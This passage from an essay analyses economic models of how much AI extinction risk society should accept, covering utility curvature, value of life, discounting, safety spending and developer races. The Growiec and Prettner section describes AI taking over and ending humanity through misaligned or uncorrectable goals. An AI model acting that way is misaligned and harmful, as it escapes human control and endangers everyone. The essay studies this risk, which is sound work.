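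The results surprised Jones. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a September 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said there was "no way" he would accept the one-in-three extinction risk that logarithmic utility implies is worth taking. He had thought he would accept perhaps half a percent, until the calculation with longer lives suggested that even his own preferences might justify a 25 percent risk.

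The cut-off therefore depends heavily on whether AI would lengthen lives. Jones called the halving of mortality "very speculative", though he added that 10 percent growth was speculative too. Even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the cut-off for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 9.7 percent. But only improvements that people wouldn't get otherwise count. If ordinary research would cure the same diseases a few decades later, the benefit of AI is only that the cures come sooner. The model leaves out this possibility by assuming that the death rate would never fall without AI.

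SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true for a γ of 2 or 3, but when γ is 1.01, the cut-off rises from 35 percent for 10 percent growth to 93 percent for a singularity. Utility in that case has an upper limit of 106, compared with 6 today, and consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 10^30 to close even half the gap. The 93 percent in the singularity column is therefore the risk that somebody with these preferences would accept for infinite consumption, and it has very little bearing on any economy that could exist.

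Jones later gave lower cut-offs for 10 percent growth in the San Francisco talk, about 2 percent for γ = 2 and 0.5 percent for γ = 3, without showing a derivation. A lower discount rate would reduce the cut-offs. At an effective rate of 0.5 percent, the working paper's formula gives 2.2 percent for γ = 2 and 0.7 percent for γ = 3. The weight given to future generations also changes the value of longer lives. When Jones discounts the future much less, the singularity cut-offs for γ = 2 move apart, to 3.1 percent without longer lives and 91 percent with them.

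With γ = 2 and no medical gains, the cut-off is still 4.9 percent, so a 1 percent extinction risk would be worth accepting. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) therefore sums up the model too strongly when it says that explosive growth outweighs extinction risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. Whether either condition is necessary depends on the size of the risk.

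### One decision on behalf of everyone

In both models, a planner decides for humanity. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), an online essay that extends the second model, calls this assumption "a big if". In practice, several companies and governments decide separately, and each has reasons to accept more risk than the planner would.

Suppose a company believes that its rivals will create a 20 percent risk of extinction whatever it does, and that joining the race would add one percentage point. It weighs its own profits against the one added point, although the public faces the full 21 percent. Jones describes the heads of AI labs as caught in this kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each may worry about safety but reasons that stopping alone would achieve little, and that it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders. Jones thinks they would agree to slow down if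 they could verify that everyone else was doing so. He thinks China would agree too, and compares a deal between two powers, checked by outside experts, to nuclear arms control.

The gains may also be unequal. If half the population became ten times richer and the other half gained nothing, the cut-off in the example without time would fall from 13 to 7 percent for γ = 2. The cut-off would be zero for the half that gained nothing. A planner who averages welfare over everyone can approve a gamble that most people would vote against.

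The cut-off is still useful as a standard for judging what the companies do, because it describes what society would choose if it could decide collectively. Jones presents it in roughly this way, and SIEPR reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

A harder problem is that the second model offers only two choices, adopting the AI now or never. Suppose the risk today is 4 percent, γ is 2, and there are no medical gains. The risk is below the cut-off, and expected welfare is 328 if the AI is adopted now and 325 if it is never adopted. But if ten years of ordinary growth would give researchers time to bring the risk down to 2 percent, waiting gives 331 and is the best choice. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk is still falling, and says that the calculation applies once the risk can fall no further. Until then, a risk below the cut-off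 shows only that adopting the AI now is better than never adopting it.

The model also assumes that ordinary growth carries no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute this, and their simulation has a present-day hazard of about 0.1 percent a year. If ordinary growth carried that hazard forever and a successful AI removed it, the cut-off for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. If the AI left the hazard unchanged, the cut-off would barely change. Removing the hazard is another way of adding years of life, so it raises the cut-off much more than extra consumption does.

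### Expected utility when everything is at stake

Maximizing expected welfare is a sensible way to make many small decisions, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to benefit from later good luck.

The usual defense is that expected utility follows from principles of consistent choice, which apply to a single gamble as well as to repeated ones, and that γ already accounts for caution. Someone with γ = 3, for example, would turn down infinite wealth if it came with a 3 percent risk of extinction. The defense is weaker for logarithmic utility, under which a singularity would justify accepting a 99.99 percent chance that everybody dies. Jones finds this result unappealing and counts it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

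But γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and people may have a separate reluctance to gamble with welfare itself. Suppose a planner takes the square root of each outcome's total welfare before averaging. For γ = 2, this lowers the cut-off for 10 percent growth from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, or from 29 to 16 percent if the death rate is halved. Longer lives still raise the acceptable risk a great deal, but we can't infer from evidence on consumption how cautious this planner should be.

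harsimony tries a related change. In that version, AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and also brings a singularity. If every additional person adds the same amount to welfare, the cut-off is 52 percent. If each adds less than the one before, it can be as low as 8 percent, depending on how quickly the additions shrink.

The same essay warns that a society may eventually be ruined if it accepts a large risk every time the benefits seem high enough. Whether this happens depends on the kind of benefit. Suppose each gamble in a series multiplies consumption by ten and carries exactly the cut-off risk from the example without time. With logarithmic utility, the first three risks are 28, 22 and 18 percent. The chance of surviving ten such gambles is only 21 percent, and it falls toward zero as the gambles continue. With γ = 2, the first three risks are 13, 1.3 and 0.13 percent,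 because each success leaves people with less to gain from the next. The chance of surviving the whole series never falls below six sevenths, or about 86 percent.

So for consumption, a γ above 1 protects a society from ruin even if it applies the rule repeatedly. This protection fails in the case that worries harsimony, where the benefit is a larger population and every new person counts equally, because there is then no upper limit on what another gamble could add.

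### A value of life taken from small risks

All these results also depend on valuing a year of life at six years' consumption, a figure that comes from small risks to individuals. Nobody has observed people accepting a 5 percent chance of extinction in exchange for more consumption.

Jones's reply, in effect, is that the utility function scales the valuation from small risks to large ones. The small risks fix the function's height at today's level of consumption, and γ determines its shape elsewhere. Multiplying $10 million by the size of the risk would overstate what people would pay to avoid large risks, because they can't pay more than they have. The utility function accounts for this limit. With γ = 2 in the example without time, people would give up 5.7 percent of their consumption to avoid a 1 percent risk and 37.5 percent to avoid a 10 percent risk, whereas multiplication would give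 6 and 60 percent.

Errors in the value of life have a moderate effect on the cut-off. Jones later used consumption of $56,000 per person instead of $40,000. If a year of life is still worth $250,000, its value falls from six years' consumption to about four and a half, and the cut-off for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 6.3 percent. If a year of life were worth twelve years' consumption, the cut-off would be 2.6 percent.

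The Covid-19 pandemic gives a rough check with a larger, shared risk, but it is hard to interpret. Jones calculates that the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP, or $3,400 per person, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. That would imply a value of about $1.1 million per life, far below the official $10 million, if the loss had eliminated the risk, but it didn't, and nobody chose the sum by weighing it against the danger. Early in the pandemic, Jones and two coauthors had estimated that Americans should be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a 0.44 percent mortality risk. That estimate relies on the usual values of life, so it can't confirm them.

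The value of γ matters more, and the evidence for it has the same weakness. harsimony puts the measured figure at around 1.5, between the rows of Jones's table. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of 10 percent for faster growth alone and 34 percent if the death rate also halves. But the measurements come from people's choices about ordinary changes in income. Applying them to a world with ten or a hundred times today's consumption assumes the utility curve keeps the same shape far beyond anyone's experience.

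These models also assume that only higher consumption and longer life make people better off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that such an objective leaves out much of what would make life good once machines can do all human work. Jones similarly wonders where he will find meaning when AI can invent better growth models than he can. Suppose that life with AI felt worse in ways money can't fix, by as much as if today's consumption had fallen by a third. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, V(fast) would drop from 342 to 317, below the 325 of ordinary growth, so the AI would not be worth adopting even with no risk of extinction.

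## Whether the calculation counts future generations

Jones's cut-offs all set the welfare of extinction at zero, so the loss from extinction is the welfare people would have had if humanity had survived. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the loss is the rest of their lives, at the value they place on their own survival. Counting future generations adds the lives of everyone who would have been born later, which increases the welfare loss but does not affect bond prices.

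The discount rate alone doesn't show whether a planner counts future generations. The effective rate in Jones's second model is ρ − b + m, where b is the yearly birth rate and m the death rate, and it equals 2 percent. A planner who ignores future births and has a ρ of 1 percent would use this rate, because the group that counts shrinks by 1 percent a year as its members die. A planner with a ρ of 2 percent who counts everyone in a population where births match deaths would use it too. With γ = 2, both would accept the same 4.9 percent risk for 10 percent growth.

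### How ρ − n sets the weight of the future

Births minus deaths give the growth rate of the population, n. If everyone has the same utility u and the population starts at N, welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) N e^(nt) u dt = N u / (ρ − n).

Time preference (ρ) reduces the weight of later years, while population growth (n) increases it by adding people. If ρ is 2 percent, the whole future is worth 50 years of the present population's welfare with a constant population, 100 years if n is 1 percent, and 1,000 years if n is 1.9 percent. Once n reaches ρ, welfare is infinite in both surviving branches and the cut-off formula gives no answer.

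The case for a low ρ is mainly moral. Longtermists believe that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Halstead (2023) explains in *Climate Change & Longtermism* that in economics this means a ρ of zero. Economists who accept a ρ of zero tend to favor stronger climate policy, because the costs of cutting emissions come early and most of the benefits come late.

Counting future generations raises the optimal level of spending on AI safety, but much of the case for spending doesn't depend on them. In Jones's 2025 model, AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. A country that cares only about its present population should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety. Adding an equal number of future people raises the figure to 29.5 percent. Both figures rest on guesses about how well the spending works. When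 Jones draws the uncertain parameters at random, the averages are 8.1 and 18.4 percent. Even a country that counts only its present population should spend at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the draws, though in a third of them it should spend nothing.

### Why a longer future can raise or lower the cut-off

In the decision to adopt a risky AI, counting a longer future adds welfare both to ordinary growth without the AI and to fast growth if humanity survives adopting it. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is 1 − V(ordinary) / V(fast), where V is total discounted welfare, so it depends only on the ratio of the two totals. If AI made every future year 10 percent better, this cut-off would be 9 percent at any discount rate. The discount rate changes the cut-off only if the proportional gain is larger in some periods than in others.

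The table uses Jones's assumption of 2 percent growth without AI, and leaves the death rate unchanged.

| ρ − n | γ = 2, 10% growth forever | γ = 1, 10% growth forever | γ = 1, 10% growth for 50 years, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 62% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 75% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 80% | 2% |

With γ = 2, ordinary growth also brings utility close to its limit of 7, and AI only gets people there sooner. As ρ − n falls from 2 percent toward zero, the total gain from faster growth rises from 17 to 40, which is still less than seven years of today's utility. V(fast), the value the gamble puts at risk, rises from 342 without limit, so the gain falls toward zero as a share of it. Jones shows that the cut-off falls to zero in this way even if AI brings a singularity.

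With logarithmic utility and permanently faster growth, the cut-off rises toward 80 percent because the AI economy's lead grows every year. But this requires 10 percent growth to continue for thousands of years, and just 1,000 years of it would multiply consumption by about 10^43. If AI raises growth for only 50 years, people end up 55 times richer than they would have been without it. That ratio then stays fixed while ordinary growth keeps making both futures better, so the cut-off eventually falls toward zero here too.

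### Existing people or all people

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen people's expected lives at any extinction risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

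The 97 percent figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting at 3 percent a year would lower it to about 44 percent. The figure also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best choice in his model is to launch at once if the risk is low and otherwise to wait, usually for less than ten years. With longer delays, too many existing people would lose their chance of a longer life.

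A total utilitarian adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so the deaths of existing people during a delay matter much less. Bostrom argued from this position in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

These two positions differ most on longer lives. The next table shows cut-offs for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth when ρ is only 0.1 percent.

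| Who counts | Faster growth only | Death rate also falls from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 3.7% | 48% |
| Everyone, if births fall to keep the population constant | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Everyone, if the birth rate stays at 1% | 0.5% | 100% |

Total utilitarianism values years of life regardless of who lives them. If the population stays constant, longer lives mean fewer new people, and the total number of life-years doesn't change. If the birth rate stays constant instead, the population grows by 0.5 percent a year, faster than the discount rate ρ, and welfare becomes infinite. The same mechanism produces the 91 percent cut-off that Jones finds with little discounting. To set a cut-off, a planner who counts everyone must therefore predict how many children people will have after AI has lengthened their lives.

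Jones holds the birth rate constant. harsimony objects that an AI able to double lifespans could presumably change births as well, and adds population growth, n, to the formula. In the singularity case, the lowest acceptable chance of survival then falls linearly as AI raises n, and reaches zero when n equals ρ. Using the logarithm of the population keeps it from reaching zero there, and lowers the cut-off in harsimony's example from 52 to 36 percent. The 36 percent depends on the unit used to measure population. harsimony sets today's population at 1, whose logarithm is zero. If population were counted in individual people, the logarithm of today's eight billion would be about 23, and extra population growth would add much less in proportion.

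### Discounting only for extinction

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, also counted future generations. It argued that the only good reason to value their welfare less than ours is that they might never exist. It therefore set ρ at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance of extinction. At that risk, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century and an expected future of 1,000 years.

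Treating the annual risk of extinction as known underestimates how long humanity can expect to last. If the risk is known to be 0.1 percent, the expected future is 1,000 years. If it is equally likely to be 0.19 percent or 0.01 percent, the average risk is still 0.1 percent, but the expected future is more than 5,000 years, because humanity would last 10,000 years on average at the lower risk.

When ρ represents extinction hazard, AI could also change it. If a successful AI cut ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year, the expected length of the future would double, and the cut-off for γ = 2 and a constant population would rise from 0.5 to 50 percent.

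### Ordinary growth and pauses

The discount rate drops out of Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI, but it matters once the economy can also grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years when it is on. With γ = 1, society should now run the AI until

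v(c) = (g − g₀) / δ − g₀ / ρ,

where v(c) is again the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g₀ is ordinary growth. With 10 percent growth, a yearly risk of 1 percent and a ρ of 5 percent, society stops when v(c) reaches 7.6, instead of 10 in Jones's version. If ρ is 1 percent, the stopping point is 6, which is the value of a year of life today, so society should never turn the AI on. Patient people can wait for ordinary growth to make them rich. In Houlden's own calculation, with a γ of 1.01, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 at the higher discount rate.

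Houlden also considers pausing before deployment so that safety research can catch up. In the example, growth with AI is 30 percent, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and a six-month pause lowers that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. Depending on γ and ρ, the pause's effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent.

Next, Houlden let the yearly risk fall by 10 or 20 percent for each year of pause and looked for the best pause length. In the original table, a pause was best only if safety improved quickly and either γ or ρ was low. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction. The code had found local optima, which were better than slightly shorter or longer pauses, and had missed better choices further away. With the new code, some pause is best for two more parameter values.

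The original conclusion was therefore too unfavorable to pausing. Suppose γ is 2, ρ is 1 percent, and the risk falls by 10 percent per year of pause. Running the AI immediately, for the best length of time, adds only 0.2 percent to welfare compared with never running it, while waiting 20 years and then running it for about six adds 1.4 percent. The model assumes that the pause itself makes AI safer, but Houlden warns that it would do so only if people used the time for safety research.

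### When the expected loss is infinite

None of these calculations includes a future in which people survive in extreme poverty. Such futures can dominate a welfare calculation even if they are very unlikely. Weitzman showed this for climate change in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007), and published the argument, which economists call the dismal theorem, in a journal as *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

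If γ is 2, each further halving of consumption at least doubles the loss of utility. If each halving is half as likely as the one before, every step adds roughly the same amount to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each is only a quarter as likely, the total is finite. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as in the first case.

Weitzman showed that ignorance can produce fat tails. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with average growth μ and spread s. If economists knew s, one safe unit of future consumption would be worth

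exp(−ρ − γμ + ½γ²s²)

today, which is finite. But they have to estimate s from limited data, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal much about their own probability. Allowing for every possible value of s gives a distribution with fatter tails. The probability of a very large fall in log consumption now declines only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The expected value is infinite for any γ above zero, and no finite amount of data can change that.

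According to a column by Ronald Bailey on Achgut, the Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman assumes societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid such risks. People don't spend unlimited amounts to avoid their own deaths. If they did, the value of a statistical life would be infinite.

Weitzman also limits the loss, using a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to the end of civilization or the natural world. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured. It depends on that number more strongly when the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly. If each halving of consumption is half as likely as the one before, raising the limit from a thousand units of utility to a million doubles the expected loss. If each is three quarters as likely, the expected loss rises almost sixtyfold.

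Setting the utility of extinction at zero doesn't limit the possible loss in Jones's utility function. With γ = 2, utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of today's level, and it has no lower limit. A planner could decide that no future is worse than extinction and set the minimum utility at zero. The largest possible loss would then be the entire value of the ordinary future. For γ = 2, that value is about 21 times as large when ρ − n is 0.1 percent as when it is 2 percent.

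## How the assumed probability of misalignment changes the result

To use a cut-off, a planner has to compare it with an estimate of q, the probability that transformative AI ends humanity once it is built. In the example without time, with tenfold consumption and γ = 2, utility is 6 without the AI and 6.9 if the AI works, so expected welfare with the AI is 6.9 × (1 − q). That is 6.56 at a q of 5 percent, 6.21 at 10 percent and 5.87 at 15 percent. Each percentage point of risk lowers expected welfare by 0.069, so it falls to 6 when q is 13 percent. The planner should adopt the AI only if q is below that level.

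Wrongly adopting an AI can lead to a much larger loss than wrongly refusing one. Adopting an AI that was certain to kill everybody loses the whole 6, whereas refusing one that was perfectly safe forgoes 0.9.

Whether the planner should let developers attempt transformative AI depends only on q, not on the probability p that the attempt succeeds. If the attempt fails, utility stays at 6. With q at 10 percent, expected welfare is 6.11 when p is 50 percent and 6.02 when p is 10 percent, so the attempt is worth allowing in both cases. With q at 15 percent, the corresponding figures are 5.93 and 5.99, so it is not worth allowing in either case. Lowering p only moves expected welfare closer to 6.

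Published estimates of extinction risk from AI usually combine the chance that transformative AI arrives with the chance that it causes extinction if it does (q), so the same estimate can lead to opposite decisions. In this example, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and is sure that transformative AI is coming has a q of 10 percent and should adopt the AI. Someone who gives the same 10 percent but thinks arrival is only 50 percent likely has a q of 20 percent and should refuse it.

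### What people estimate

The table gives some of the figures cited by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner. Many of the individual figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Who | Estimated probability of catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) | 0.38% |
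| Metaculus, a forecasting website (extinction by 2100) | about 3% |
| AI researchers, median of a large survey | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Toby Ord, philosopher (by 2100) | about 10% |
| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | about 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | above 95% |

The highest figure is almost ten thousand times the lowest. The 13 percent flip point and the 4.9 percent cut-off from Jones's model with 10 percent growth and γ = 2 both fall in the middle of the range. The people in the table also answered somewhat different questions, since some meant extinction and others included a permanent loss of control.

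The survey covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The mean answers were above 10 percent and exceeded the medians because a minority gave very high answers. An expected-welfare calculation should use the mean, because expected welfare is linear in q, the probability of misalignment. If q is equally likely to be 1 percent or 25 percent, the planner should act as if it were 13 percent.

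But an average of experts' opinions is only useful if the opinions are informative. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a response to Jones by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives several reasons to doubt that they are. People are bad at handling small probabilities, vivid scenarios come to mind too easily, and answers depend on how questions are worded. Lashkari also quotes critics of the survey. One said that its funders and designers were already worried about existential risk, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions took that perspective for granted. Forecasting websites have a different problem, because Metaculus users lose nothing by predicting survival when no one could collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

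Growiec and Prettner also cite Field, who found that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Part of the disagreement comes from how much each expert knows about the arguments in AI safety. If this is right, hardly anybody believes the average figure, and better information about which camp is correct would be very valuable.

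Agreeing on the probability of doom would not settle the value of the gamble, which also depends on the chance of a good outcome. Growiec and Prettner show this with the four probabilities introduced earlier, covering arrival, takeover, initial misalignment and the inability to correct goals later. Setting each to one half gives the 19 percent chance of doom and only a 6 percent chance of what they call cornucopia, explosive growth under an AI that stays aligned. If arrival is certain, takeover has a probability of 80 percent, and the last two probabilities are 10 percent each, the chance of doom falls slightly to 15 percent, but the chance of cornucopia rises to 65 percent. Nobody has yet asked experts for these four numbers separately, so Growiec and Prettner had to invent them.

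### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so little risk

The April 2026 revision of Growiec and Prettner's paper compares a world in which AI takes over with one in which people stay in charge. After a takeover, AI may end humanity in several ways. It may not care about people at all. Its goal may leave out something they need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them, such as a new addictive drug. An AI that starts with good goals may fail to revise them as the side effects of rapid growth build up. Or it may stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

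Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

Consuming only the survival minimum gives zero utility, the same as death. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year if people stay in charge, and at between 5 and 40 percent after a takeover. In the main case, where growth after a takeover is 30 percent, ρ is 3 percent and γ is 1.5, a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. Only LeCun's figure in the table above is clearly below that.

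This is far stricter than Jones's cut-offs, and γ explains only part of the difference. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the survival minimum. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, the minimum is one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, this gap makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones's figure is six. The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates and changes only the value of life.

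| γ | Value of a year of life in their calibration, in years of consumption | Their cut-off | Cut-off if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

If the survival minimum were a more believable $1,000 a year, the cut-off for γ = 1.5 would be about 9 percent. The claim that almost no extinction risk is tolerable therefore depends on an implausibly low minimum. The paper's broader point, that the acceptable risk is much lower when γ is above 1, holds in both columns.

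The low minimum also makes the results extremely sensitive to γ. In February 2026 Growiec presented the model with a main case of γ = 2, in which the cut-off was about one in 100,000. Two months later the main case was γ = 1.5, and the cut-off was more than 200 times as high. With Jones's value of life, the same change would only have doubled it. (At a γ of 0.7, fast growth makes welfare infinite, and the planner should take any risk short of certain death.)

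Discounting makes later extinction more acceptable. In the main case, an AI certain to end humanity would still be worth having if it did so at least 196 years after taking over. With Jones's value of life, 63 years would be enough. If extinction is possible but not certain, and would come after 50 years, the planner should accept a probability of up to about 1.2 percent. At a ρ of 3 percent, welfare 50 years away has 22 percent of its full weight, so this limit is between four and five times the one for immediate extinction.

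Growiec and Prettner also let the yearly hazard rise with consumption, as in Aschenbrenner's original model. If the hazard rises without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the main case should never accept the takeover. If the hazard levels off, the planner should accept at most about 0.009 percent a year, or 1.7 percent with γ = 1.

Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much people would give up to make the AI safe, using γ = 1, the case favorable to taking risks. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. The share is so large because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so losing seven eighths of it puts people only about seven years behind. The first years would be terrible, but the loss would soon stop mattering much. Even if the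 risks of initial misalignment and of uncorrectable goals are only 1 percent each, the planner should give up a quarter of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, they calculate the value of complete safety, which may not be achievable at any level of spending.

### Spending money to lower q

People can change q. In the tenfold example, an AI with a q of 15 percent isn't worth adopting. If safety research halved q, expected welfare would rise from 5.87 to 6.38, and the AI would be worth adopting.

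Jones's 2025 paper asks how much to spend on this, assuming that AI will be built anyway. If avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, as the usual value of life implies, and the danger comes in 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably spend 5 to 10 percent of their income each year until then. But this assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In the model, spending a share x of income every year lowers the risk to

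q(x) = q₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)],

where q₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In the baseline already described, q₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Jones also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Nobody has evidence for either of the last two numbers.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year for a decade |
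|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

The optimal share of GDP to spend on safety rises with q₀, but less than proportionally. Solving Jones's equation for larger risks gives about 33 percent of GDP at a q₀ of 5 percent and 40 percent at 10 percent. The share rises more slowly than the risk because each additional sacrifice hurts more than the last and removes less risk, since the easiest risks to remove are eliminated first. Even in the baseline, spending almost a sixth of GDP on safety only reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

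More effective spending can raise or lower the best share. There is little reason to spend money if it has almost no effect, and if it is very effective, a small amount achieves most of the benefit. The best share is therefore below the baseline in both of the last two rows.

Under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, society should spend nothing if q₀ is below about 0.24 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent would therefore justify some spending, but LeCun's estimate would not. Jones's practical suggestion is much smaller than the model's results. In an October 2025 talk, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, easy to justify.

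Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted Jones's main conclusion but doubted that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones's model assumes. As a test, Chevalier roughly estimated that the United States spent about $3 billion on a program that lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population by 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that is about 4,100 lives saved on average, at around $750,000 each, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model. The government spent this little even though 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority.

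The low spending may mean that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that the public can't tell whether a government is spending enough on such a small risk. Chevalier thinks this second problem would be worse for AI, because astronomers can track an asteroid but the probability of an AI disaster is subjective.

Countries also have a reason to leave the spending to others, since safer AI protects everybody. If Jones's effectiveness figure describes what the whole world could achieve together, a country with a quarter of the world's output acting alone would get only a quarter of the effect from each percent of GDP it spends. The best share of GDP for it to spend would fall from 15.8 percent to 1.5 percent. Smaller countries acting alone would do best to spend nothing. If every country followed its own interest, total spending would be far too low.

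Lashkari also objected that Jones separates safety spending from AI development, while most proposals for reducing the risk would change how fast companies develop AI. For example, a rule that delays a dangerous system lowers q but also postpones the system's benefits, and a safety budget would not include that loss.

### Waiting to learn what q is

A planner who is unsure about q may also be able to learn more before deciding. Suppose again that q is equally likely to be 1 or 25 percent. Adopting the AI immediately gives an expected welfare of 6.00, so the planner is almost indifferent between adopting and refusing it. If research could reveal q first, the planner would adopt the AI at 1 percent, for a welfare of 6.83, and refuse it at 25 percent, for a welfare of 6, which averages 6.42. Learning q would therefore raise expected welfare by about 7 percent of today's welfare, which could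 justify a considerable delay.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this choice in an economy where many sectors can adopt a new technology and society gradually learns how dangerous it is. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. As Jones notes in summarizing the paper, the case for delay depends on damage being irreversible. If society could undo the damage, it could adopt the technology at once and stop using it if it turned out to be dangerous.

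Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, provided the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity. For example, suppose that adopting a technology today brings a benefit of 1 this year, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, which everybody will find out next year. If it is dangerous and society has already adopted it, the damage will be four times next year's productivity. If productivity doubles from 1 to 2 by next year, the expected damage is 0.8, so adopting today is worthwhile. If it triples, the expected damage is 1.2 but this year's benefit is still 1, so society should wait.

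Private firms will adopt new technology too quickly if other people bear some of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for all sectors helps, but generally isn't enough to produce the best outcome. In many scenarios of a model by Gans, making companies pay for harm afterward works better than restricting them in advance. This is a serious argument for relying on liability for ordinary accidents, but it can't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay.

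Extinction also limits what society can learn. Acemoglu and Lensman consider misuse, where survivors may learn from an early disaster. Extinction leaves no survivors, so evidence about q has to come from safety tests, smaller accidents or near misses. Waiting is therefore valuable only if these help distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 25 percent risk.

### How competition changes arrival and risk

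Competition between developers can change both p and q. Suppose it raises p, the chance that transformative AI arrives within a decade, from 40 to 60 percent, and q, the chance that the AI is misaligned, from 10 to 20 percent. The chance of extinction then triples, from 4 to 12 percent. In the tenfold example, the AI becomes a bad gamble because of the rise in q, not the rise in p.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

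Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the risk changes direction at a critical market size. A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI below that size and to lose above it, but firms race even when they can expect to lose.

Such a race can be rational for each firm. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 20, a rival winning safely at 0, and extinction at −100, and that q is 20 percent whoever wins. Winning has an expected value of −4, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the rival wins, the expected value is −20, so a firm that expects its rival to continue should try to win.

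Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances, including mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit to safety, and a cautious public developer. A government therefore can't take q as given and compare it with a cut-off to decide whether to allow AI, because the rules it sets for the industry will partly determine q.

### The objection that q is only a guess

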